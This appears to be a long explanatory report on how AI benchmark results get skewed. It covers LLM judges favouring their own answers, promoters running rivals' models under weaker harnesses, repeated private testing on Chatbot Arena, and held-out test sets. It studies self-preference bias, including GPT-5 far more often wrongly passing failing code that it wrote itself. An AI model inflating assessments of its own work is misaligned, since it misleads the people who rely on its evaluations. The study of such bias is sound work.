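| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
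| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model comes first on its own benchmark, and Claude comes last on the other two. Claude's self-bias is −0.550, which is 1.123 minus the mean of 1.564 and 1.782.

Xu and colleagues also tested the roles of writing texts and scoring translations separately. In one test, a model wrote the texts and MetricX-QE, an automatic translation metric, scored the translations. In another, the models judged translations of human-written texts.

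| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Writes the texts and judges | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Judges only (human-written texts) | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

MetricX-QE also comes from Google, but the formula compares Gemini's ranks on different benchmarks, so most of any bias towards Gemini cancels out if it is equal on everyone's texts.

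Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because every model's self-bias is larger when it both writes and judges than when it only writes. This shows that judging adds to the bias from writing. The evidence that writing adds to the bias from judging is weaker. Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed a larger self-bias when they only judged than when they did both, though on different texts, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others.

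Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why writing the texts helps a model. First, a model asked to write a text together with its translation seems to avoid text it can't translate well. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without a translation, the error score was 8.49, compared with 2.73 when it wrote both. But self-bias persisted when the models wrote only the texts, so the researchers put more weight on the second reason. They suggest that models fall back on a narrow set of phrases in languages they know poorly, and can translate those phrases more easily than their rivals can. Each model's texts were more similar to its own texts on other topics than to the other models' texts.

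At the extreme, 22.3% of Gemini's texts broke down into repetition, as did 5.8% of GPT-4.1's. When the models translated Gemini's broken Aymara texts, Gemini kept the repetition slightly less often than the other two, at 90.4% compared with 94.2% for each of them. This can explain only a small part of the self-bias, since none of Claude's texts broke down and it still had the largest self-bias when it did both jobs.

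If narrow phrasing is the cause, more varied texts should reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues tested this on Aymara and Bemba by comparing the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts with the 50 least varied. When the models only wrote the texts, self-bias was smaller with the more varied texts, shrinking from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.205 to slightly above zero for Claude. When the models also judged, Claude's shrank less, from −0.685 to −0.600, and GPT-4.1's barely changed.

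Self-bias was also weaker in languages the models know well. When the models wrote chatbot prompts in English and Korean and judged the replies, Gemini and Claude showed almost none. GPT-4.1 still had a self-bias of about −0.2 in both languages, nearly the same as in Bemba. Most commercial benchmarks are in English, so the Bemba and Aymara results probably overstate the problem for those benchmarks, but judging by GPT-4.1, self-bias doesn't always disappear in English.

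### When a model does worse on its own questions

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects. They had models from several developers write 16,669 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and had a panel of models answer them. They compared each model family's accuracy on questions written by its own models with its accuracy on the other questions. On the English computer science questions, GPT scored 2.6 points higher on its own family's questions and Gemini 1.8 points higher, but Qwen scored 3.1 points lower and Claude 9.1 points lower.

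Zheng and colleagues point out that a model family may write harder questions, which lower every model's score, so Claude's result doesn't mean that it writes tests that are unfair to itself. Their figures allow a rough correction, which subtracts the difference between the whole panel's score on that family's questions and its score on the other questions.

| Family | Own-family difference | Whole panel's difference | Remainder |
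|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

(Differences are in percentage points.) The correction turns Gemini's advantage into a small disadvantage and Qwen's disadvantage into a small advantage. Claude is still behind, but its score on its own questions is based on only 243 answers. The correction is crude because the panel's figures include the family's own models and cover only questions that a program could score.

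The contrast with Silencer may come from the reference answers. Zheng and colleagues dropped about 11% of the questions, including those flagged as ambiguous or as having a wrong reference answer. If wrong reference answers cause most self-bias, as Yuan and colleagues found, dropping those questions should remove much of it.

A company that uses its own model to help write a benchmark can't show that the test is fair by pointing out that the model scores lower on it than on public benchmarks, because the new questions may be harder for every model. A better check is to compare the model's lead over rivals on items it helped draft with its lead on similar items that people wrote alone. If it leads by six points on the first set and one point on the second, its help probably accounts for about five points of its lead on the first. Outsiders can run this check only if the company records and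 publishes which items the model helped write.

### Why LLM judges prefer their own answers

Many builders use an LLM judge for long answers because paying experts to read thousands of them is expensive. If the judge is also one of the models being compared, it may score its own answers too highly. But a strong model's answers will often be better and should rank first, so a high win rate doesn't prove bias.

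Ansari and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. They take the average rank that the seven other judges give an answer and subtract the rank it gets from the model that wrote it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, ranking its own answers around 1.7 on average when the other judges ranked them around 4.7.

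Claude Opus 5's bias was 0.97, but this may understate its preference for its own answers. The other judges already ranked those answers around second, so always ranking them first would have moved them up only about one place.

The main test hid the authors' names, but the bias appeared anyway. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so the judges are probably responding to something in the text itself.

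In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had older open-weight models from four families judge pairs of answers, but no model judged its own. Judges gave their own family's answers between 3.4 and 8.4 points more support than judges from other families gave the same answers. The wording of their own family's answers was also about twice as predictable to them, word for word. Accounting for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, which suggests that familiar wording is part of the cause but doesn't prove it.

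*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) fits this explanation. Ten models judged sets of story requirements that they had selected from a shared list, so the selections carried no writing style. Without labels showing who had made each selection, the judges no longer preferred their own. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Ansari and colleagues may have seen no such increase because they showed model names, and a model doesn't necessarily recognise its own name.

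Much of the reported bias may not be favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that studies often look for bias on questions the judge itself got wrong. These tend to be hard questions, on which the judge may be guessing. So they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the judge was just as likely to prefer it. In one reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer 33.5% of the time, but chose other models' wrong answers even more often. About half of the earlier results they re-examined were no longer statistically significant after this correction.

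Guessing could also explain some of Ansari and colleagues' smaller effects. A judge that ranks at random puts every answer in the middle on average, which is higher than a weak answer deserves. The two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers in the study, so part of their bias may come from guessing. But guessing can't explain how GPT-5.6 Sol's answers moved from the middle to near the top.

### Which repairs work

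The most reliable fix is to score answers with a program wherever possible, because a model acting as judge can favour its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly judge that it had passed if GPT-5 had written the program. Part of this gap arose because GPT-5's mistakes are harder to spot. When programs were grouped by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest.

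The bias was weaker when the judges checked whether answers followed simple instructions, such as not using commas. Most models still favoured their own answers, but the effect was statistically clear for only two of the twelve.

Zheng and colleagues used automatic scoring wherever they could, but about 22% of the answers in BenchBench's final set still needed a judge. A program also marks answers against the reference even when the reference is wrong, so automatic scoring would not have changed A's 20-point win over B.

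Builders can use a panel of judges from several developers to score answers that need judgment. In Pombal and colleagues' test of simple instructions, a majority vote of judges from five families was at least as accurate as the individual judges and less biased, though some bias remained. They also found that GPT-5 scored itself about four points too high on HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, which an OpenAI model normally grades. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were especially prone to this bias, so a panel is most useful there.

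Averaging the judges' rankings doesn't make a panel neutral. If GPT-5.6 Sol is one of eight equally weighted judges, its 2.94-place bias towards itself improves its average rank by 0.37 places (2.94 / 8). The smaller Qwen model gains 0.04 places, and a specialised model with no judge on the panel gains nothing. It is therefore better to choose judges from developers with no model in the comparison. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of their panel changed 18.5% of pairwise results, relative to a panel that represented all four families equally. Even well-chosen judges can share a preference, such as one for long answers.

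Human experts who don't know which model wrote each answer can check whether the LLM judges are right. Ansari and colleagues' physician review was still incomplete, so nobody yet knows whether doctors would agree with GPT-5.6 Sol or with the other judges. The dispute over clinical tools, discussed later, also involves comparisons between LLM judges and physicians.

Experts disagree too, so it takes many judgments to confirm a small gap between two models. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two language-technology researchers gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 pairs of answers. Experts also can't correct a rubric that they have to follow. A horticulturist marking the gardening test would still deduct a point for a missing ladder warning, even if they would give a friend the same answer as the chatbot. Builders can find out whether the rubric conflicts with experts' own preferences by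 asking them which answer they prefer before showing them the rubric.

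## How the competing models are set up and run

A benchmark with a fair mix of questions and accurate marking can still produce a misleading ranking, because the ranking also depends on how the models are run. In a promoter-built test, the promoter usually runs its rivals' models as well as its own. It decides which version of each rival model to test, which prompt and tools to use, and how long to spend finding out why a score looks low.

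### Faults that only one side looks for

Suppose the engineers who built S, the specialised tax model, run it against G on 100 questions. Each model would get 70 right if everything worked, but each run has its own software fault that turns six correct answers into misses. The engineers expected S to score about 70, so when it scores 64, they look for the fault and fix it. They had no firm expectation for G, so they accept its 64 as plausible, and S wins by six points. They were right to fix S's run, but they should have checked G's as well.

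In *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, Boulesteix and Eugster (2012) describe this habit among researchers who compare their own new method with existing ones. They add that such researchers may unintentionally choose poor settings for the competing methods or use a variant that experts know to be inferior, and may leave out the best competitors, consciously or not. Their example is software that classifies patients by gene activity. Over twelve years, hundreds of papers presented new methods for this, and almost all claimed to beat the existing ones. Steady progress might explain some of these claims, but most rested on a few small datasets. Boulesteix and Eugster don't measure how much of the apparent superiority came from unequal care.

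They call for neutral comparisons, meaning studies done mainly to compare methods, by authors who have no favourite. They also warn against ignoring the new method's results and trusting the paper's ranking of the others, because the authors may have given the other methods little attention. Those methods' scores may therefore be too low, and not necessarily by the same amount. A reader who ignores the promoter's row in a table of results has the same problem.

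### Versions, prompts and limits

A promoter can also pick a weak version of a rival. The gardening company did this when it tested the free chatbots, although it had a reason. Timing can have the same effect. If the makers of S test G in March and announce the result in September, G's developer may have released a better model by then, while S has had six months of updates. How testers access a model can also matter. One question in the dispute over clinical tools is whether to query a product through a browser or its programming interface (API).

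OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, discloses many of its test settings in footnotes. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra a paragraph of advice about writing clean code, similar to one in its coding product Codex, and says it did not optimise the paragraph for the test. Astra still finished 0.2 and 0.4 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the benchmark's two versions. On ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI lifted the six-hour time limit for its own two models, though it says they are fast enough that this makes little difference.

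Other footnotes describe efforts to be fair to rivals. For one computer-use benchmark, OpenAI took Claude Opus 5's score from the leaderboard kept by the benchmark's creators. For its own test of computer-use safety, it ran every company's model in the same generic harness. In one case, unfavourable settings lowered the score of OpenAI's own older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A limit of 300 turns held it to 5.5% on a set of recent software vulnerabilities, and it reached 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits. Astra scored 39.0%, so the lower figure makes its improvement over Sol look bigger.

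The launch page also shows how uncertain a rival's score can be. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Fortune compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra, at 97.6%, led throughout, but its lead ranged from about 10 to 20 points depending on the figure used. OpenAI also raised two other Anthropic scores. It told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the harness, the run and the exact version of the model.

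### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The best-documented harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, not OpenAI, builds the games and tests the models. AI companies are among its donors, but its testing policy gives sponsors no influence over methods or results.

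On launch day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both come from the same "Semi-Private" set of games, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished and uses for its leaderboard, so the games can't explain the gap. The two setups differed mainly in how much of its earlier work the model could use at each step.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but not the private reasoning it produced before each action. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one step to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long (OpenAI calls this condensing "compaction").

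The two headline scores also come from different effort levels, which control how much a model reasons. ARC Prize published the scores for all effort levels.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at max effort and 45.1 points at high effort. ARC Prize runs each combination once, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be chance. In the standard harness, changing only the effort level moves the score by 45 points. A competitor that tested Astra in that harness at low effort could have truthfully reported a score of 17.5%.

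OpenAI had made its case for the other harness two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled its developers because it had solved open mathematical problems and beaten commercial video games. They looked at its attempts and found that the official harness discarded its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning and sells them that way, so a test without that reasoning measures a setup that few customers use.

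This is a good argument, and OpenAI seems to have found a real handicap. Its investigation is also an example of the habit that Boulesteix and Eugster describe. OpenAI investigated because its own model had done badly, and it had no similar reason to investigate a low score for Claude.

ARC Prize, by contrast, uses its standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and it expects a future artificial general intelligence to manage under those conditions. It originally barred custom harnesses from the official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who built the software around it. The Decoder reported on a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

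OpenAI's two settings aren't that sort of harness, and ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted the distinction. In his reply, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any API customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he finds this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them.

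Each score is therefore a fair result for the harness used, but the comparison on OpenAI's launch page is a problem. It puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which both come from the standard harness. OpenAI discloses Astra's harness in a footnote, but not that the other two models used a different one.

In the standard harness, Astra's best score is 32.5 points above Opus 5's, compared with 69.7 points on OpenAI's page. Even the smaller gap favors Astra a little, because ARC Prize tried six effort levels for Astra, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a score for only one, "high", because the testing window was short. Taking the best of several attempts itself raises a score, as the next section explains. With both models at "high", Astra leads by 24.6 points, although the two companies may not mean the same thing by "high".

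Opus 5 also does far better in other harnesses. The Next Web reports that it completed every level in one built by Nvidia, and Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, advertises a score of 99.95%. The Strands harness let Opus 5 write and run programs and search a log of the game, so the conditions differ from those behind Astra's 99.9%, and the games may also differ. But these results suggest that 30.2% isn't the limit of what Opus 5 can do. Astra's lead is about 70 points if only Astra has a helpful harness, between 25 and 33 if neither does, and perhaps nothing if both do.

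### Physicians as the competitor

When a company compares its system with people, it also sets the conditions under which the people work. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so ARC Prize treats results from harnesses with such tools separately. But people remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so in that respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the human conditions than the standard harness is.

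The rules matter more in medicine, where companies use such comparisons to claim that a system outperforms doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft preprint, presents a benchmark made from 304 difficult New England Journal of Medicine cases. The participant gets a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. Microsoft also built MAI-DxO, the system it was promoting, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors with different roles.

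MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3, correctly diagnosed 80% of the cases in a low-cost configuration and 85.5% in its most accurate one. The 21 physicians averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%. Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), described the system's accuracy as more than four times that of experienced physicians.

The physicians were experienced, with a median of 12 years in practice, but 17 of them worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. In real life they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues barred the physicians from using search engines, language models or any other online source, because the published cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. They acknowledge that physicians can normally look things up and consult colleagues. The physicians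 used the same text interface as the AI systems, which is a much less natural way to work for a doctor than for a language model.

Another mismatch is that the physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the headline AI scores cover all 304. This probably didn't help Microsoft. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so using the same cases for both would probably have widened the gap.

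MAI-DxO's closest competitor was o3 on its own, rather than a physician. With a minimal prompt, o3 got 78.6% right, 3.3 points less than MAI-DxO without a budget, a difference that was not statistically significant. The MAI-DxO configuration that combines several panels scored 85.5%, which was significantly better than o3. MAI-DxO's clearer advantage was cost. Its tests came to $4,735 per case without a budget and about $2,400 in the low-cost version, against $7,850 for o3 alone. But the minimal prompt included an instruction to order enough tests to reach a diagnosis and nothing about money, while MAI-DxO has a panel member whose job is to argue for cheaper tests. Adding a sentence to o3's prompt asking it to keep costs down would have made the comparison fairer.

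In October 2026 Microsoft published a new version of the study in Science that changed the rules to allow physicians reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on the very hard cases the system scored 83% and physicians with reference materials scored 36%. *Better than a Doctor* (Park, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, adds that these materials included textbooks and internet search, and that physicians without them scored 22%.

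| | 2025 preprint | 2026 Science paper |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 80–85.5% | 83% |
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | 22% |
| Physicians with references | – | 36% |

The two figures for physicians without references are the most comparable, and they are nearly equal, which suggests that the task stayed about as hard. The difference between 19.9% and 36% doesn't show that physicians improved, because the rules changed. The 85.5% from 2025 shouldn't be compared with the 36% from 2026 either, since the system's configuration may also differ. The best estimate of how much the ban on references lowered physicians' scores is therefore the 14-point difference within the 2026 study. This estimate assumes that the physicians in the two conditions were similarly skilled and that none of those with internet access found the published case.

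MAI-DxO still leads by 47 points. But *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) gives the headline multiple as "more than twice", down from "more than four times" in 2025. Most of that change comes from letting physicians look things up. On more typical emergency cases the gap was smaller still, at 80% to 47%. Park notes that the physicians were still generalists, and that specialists or teams would handle such difficult cases in a hospital. Microsoft has started a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with real patients, whose diagnoses can't be looked up in a journal.

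### Showing a product at its best

A promoter can reply that it should be free to show its product at its best. Customers don't buy a model in a neutral harness, and any customer can turn on the two settings behind Astra's 99.9%. Giving every model identical settings can also be unfair, because developers train their models to work with different features. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface, without features that Claude's interface already offered.

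The reply justifies publishing 99.9% as Astra's score, but it justifies the claim that Astra beats Claude only if Claude was also run at its best. For that, the promoter has to put as much effort into its rivals' models as into its own, or let rivals enter their own models.

Spending the same number of hours on each model does not make the effort equal, because engineers know their own product better. A promoter can reduce this advantage by using each rival's latest version with the settings its developer recommends, and by giving every model the same tools and number of attempts. It also needs a rule for suspicious results. For example, the makers of S could have decided in advance to look for faults whenever any model scored well below its usual level on similar tests, which would have led them to check G's 64%.

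When makers enter their own models, each model is run by a team that knows it well and wants to find its bugs. But each team is also tempted to build a harness for that one test, as the Duke result shows, so the organiser needs something like Chollet's rule on general-purpose settings. A spending limit would also help if the organiser sticks to it. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, yet all 12 of its Astra runs cost more than $17,000.

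Some rivals will decline to take part, but the promoter can still send them the settings and their model's answers before publication and give them time to point out mistakes. Similarly, when a model is compared with physicians, the promoter can let them work with the references, colleagues and software they would normally use, on cases whose answers aren't yet public.

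## Repeated tuning on a test, and what a held-out set corrects

A company that owns a benchmark can run it as often as it likes. The makers of S, the specialised tax model, may run their test every week for six months to decide which training examples to add, which prompt to keep and which version to release. G's developer doesn't have the test, so G's first run on it is the final comparison.

An engineer who sees S miss a question about amended tax returns can add a line about them to S's prompt. S then gets that question right, though few customers may ask about them. The company can also fit S to the test without anyone reading the questions, by keeping whichever version scores highest.

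### The gain from picking the best version

Suppose the company has k equally good versions of S. Each would get 70% right on an unlimited supply of similar questions, but the test has only 400, so each version's score differs from 70% by chance. The typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. If the company picks the version with the highest score, that version leads the others only by chance.

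If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the k scores will exceed 70% by an average of m standard errors, where m is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Versions tried (k) | m | Average gain, independent errors | Average gain, errors correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.7 points | 1.3 points |
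| 10 | 1.54 | 3.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.7 points | 2.9 points |

The last column is more realistic because the scores of versions of one model tend to err in the same direction. If the 400 questions happen to cover topics that S handles well, every version scores high. This shared error doesn't affect which version comes first, and it averages out to zero, so only the error specific to each version produces a gain. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of that specific part is √(1 − ρ) times the standard error, or half the standard error when ρ is 0.75.

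The gain grows slowly with the number of versions but depends heavily on the size of the test. With 100 questions instead of 400, the best of ten independent versions would score about seven points too high.

Real versions also differ in quality, so the highest score partly reflects a better model. Suppose the versions' true accuracies and the luck in their scores each have a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The highest of ten scores will then be about five points above the average. Half of that lead is real improvement, and the other half will disappear on new questions.

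A rival model tested only once gains nothing from luck on average. A company that repeatedly tunes its own model on the test can therefore announce a lead of two to four points over an equally good rival, even without contamination or altered answers.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Developers can do the same on a test that they don't own. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

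*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers had tested several unreleased versions under code names and published only the score of the version they chose. Between January and March 2025, Google tested ten private versions, and Meta tested 27 shortly before releasing Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. The paper found no private versions from academic labs.

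Many of the study's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they started looking into the site after one of their models seemed to appear in too few contests.

To see how much luck could affect a rating, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. One copy was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

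LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' ratings had overlapping margins of error, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that picks the higher of two noisy ratings gains from that noise. A single pair can't show how large the gain usually is. If the margins are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about ten points, and picking the higher-rated of two identical copies would gain about six points on average.

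The two sides also disagree about how much a developer gains by testing many versions. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and these figures are hard to reconcile. LMArena objects that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes.

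After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of roughly six points, so by the table above, the luckiest of 50 equally good versions would gain about 14 points, close to LMArena's estimate. For ten versions to produce a gain of 100 points, their ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance could explain after that many votes. Gains this large are possible only if voters really like some versions much more than others.

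LMArena considers that a good thing, since private testing then helps developers find their best model. But the voters' favourite may not be the best model for other purposes, or even the model that customers get. The Decoder reports that Meta acknowledged using a version of Llama 4 tuned for the leaderboard, and that the ordinary version did much worse when Meta submitted it.

Testing many versions also gives a developer more data for tuning, because Arena sends users' prompts to the models under test. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They also trained a model on different mixtures of examples. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts in Arena's style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out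 that an LLM judge scores ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Still, the gain was largely confined to prompts like Arena's, as one would expect from tuning to a test.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of April 2026, gives a model tested on the site before release only a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes after release. In 2025, LMArena had planned to do this only for developers that tested more than ten versions at once. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had all but stopped appearing in contests, though only 47 were officially retired. But developers may still test many versions and receive the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, such as three versions at a time, and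 for every score to be published permanently.

Fresh votes reduce the gain from luck, because a version that was lucky before release is no more likely than any other to be lucky afterwards. If Arena adds 3,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones, the gain falls by about half, and if it discards the old votes, the gain disappears. But fresh votes don't correct for tuning to the tastes of Arena's voters, because the new votes come from people with the same tastes.

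### What a held-out set removes

A held-out test set works much like the fresh votes. Nobody who trains, tunes or selects a model may see the test's questions, reference answers or scores until the final measurement. If engineers use scores on a set of questions to pick the best of ten versions, the set isn't held out, even if they never read the questions.

Suppose the makers of S write 800 questions, 80% of them lookups, and randomly divide them into two sets of 400. They use one set during development and hold out the other. On new questions with this mix, S would score 83% and G 78%, as in the earlier example.

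On the development set, S scores 89%. One of the six extra points comes from four answers that leaked into its training data, two come from prompt changes that correct its answers to eight particular questions, and about three come from picking the best of ten versions. The company then freezes the version, the prompt and the harness, and runs both models once on the held-out set.

The four leaked answers don't help S on the held-out set, because its questions are different. The prompt changes don't help either, unless they also improve S's answers to other questions, in which case the improvement is real and should count. The chosen version was lucky on the development set, but it is as likely to be unlucky as lucky on the held-out set. S therefore scores 83% on average, and its lead over G falls from 11 points to five.

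Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an example of a score that depended on old questions. In an informal test from 2023, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems posted on the programming site Codeforces before 2021, but none of ten recent ones.

### What a held-out set leaves in place

The remaining five-point lead depends on the company's choice of questions, and a firm with harder cases would still do better with G.

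| Questions | S's score | G's score | S's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set, 80% lookups | 89% | 78% | 11 points |
| Held-out set by the same team, 80% lookups | 83% | 78% | 5 points |
| Another firm's questions, 30% lookups | 65.5% | 73% | −7.5 points |

A random split makes the two halves of the test similar, so the held-out half can expose overfitting to the development half but not a bias that both halves share. If the gardening company's rubric gives a point for ladder warnings, it gives that point on the held-out questions too. If model A drafts the reference answers and nobody checks them, A still beats the better model B by 20 points on questions that no engineer has seen. A harness that suits only one model, or a filter that keeps the questions a rival gets wrong, also biases both halves.

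The team that wrote the held-out questions still knows what they are like. It can't train S on those questions, but it can train S on many similar ones. Rivals could do the same only if the company published a detailed description of the test.

Outsiders also can't tell whether a company kept its own test questions private, so it is better for a third party to hold them. The questions may still leak when the tester runs a model through its developer's API. As Truong and colleagues point out, each call sends the full question to the developer, which could log it and later use it for training. A held-out set is therefore most trustworthy the first time anyone uses it.

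### How a held-out set wears out

If the makers of S run 20 versions on the held-out set and publish the best score, they recover the 4.3-point gain that the set was supposed to remove. They can gain even more by using each score to decide what to try next.

An extreme case shows how much information the scores contain. Suppose someone who knows nothing about tax submits 100 sheets of random answers to 400 yes-or-no questions and sees only each sheet's score, not the correct answers. About half the sheets score slightly above 50% and the rest slightly below. The person reverses every answer on the low-scoring sheets, then takes a majority vote of all 100 sheets on each question. The combined sheet will get about 65% of these 400 questions right, but only about 50% of other questions.

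Organisers of machine-learning competitions met this problem long before chatbots, because teams submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. They tried rounding the scores and limiting the number of entries, but had little theory to guide them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a rule with mathematical guarantees. A team sees a new score only if its entry beats its previous best by a set margin, and otherwise sees its old score again. A team would then learn almost nothing from most of the 100 random sheets. The method also worked well when Blum and Hardt tested it on real entries from a competition on the website Kaggle.

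The Ladder slows overfitting to the test but doesn't stop it, especially if a team has several accounts, so the organiser eventually has to write new questions. A follow-up, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), found that the number of test items needed to keep the leaderboard accurate grows in proportion to the number of accounts. It also grows with the cube of the desired accuracy, so halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many items. A developer that tests ten versions under ten code names is in much the same position as a team with ten accounts.

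### FrontierMath

It can be hard to establish whether a test is held out at all. For example, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns its 300 core problems, but Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, couldn't reveal this at first.

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved slightly more than 25%, according to Fortune (2025). On the same day, Epoch AI released the fifth version of the FrontierMath paper, the first to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

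The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew wide attention to the funding in January 2025. According to the post, contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules to prevent leaks, such as not emailing about the problems. Many of them assumed that no AI company would see the problems. In the comments, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the organisation should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the funding.

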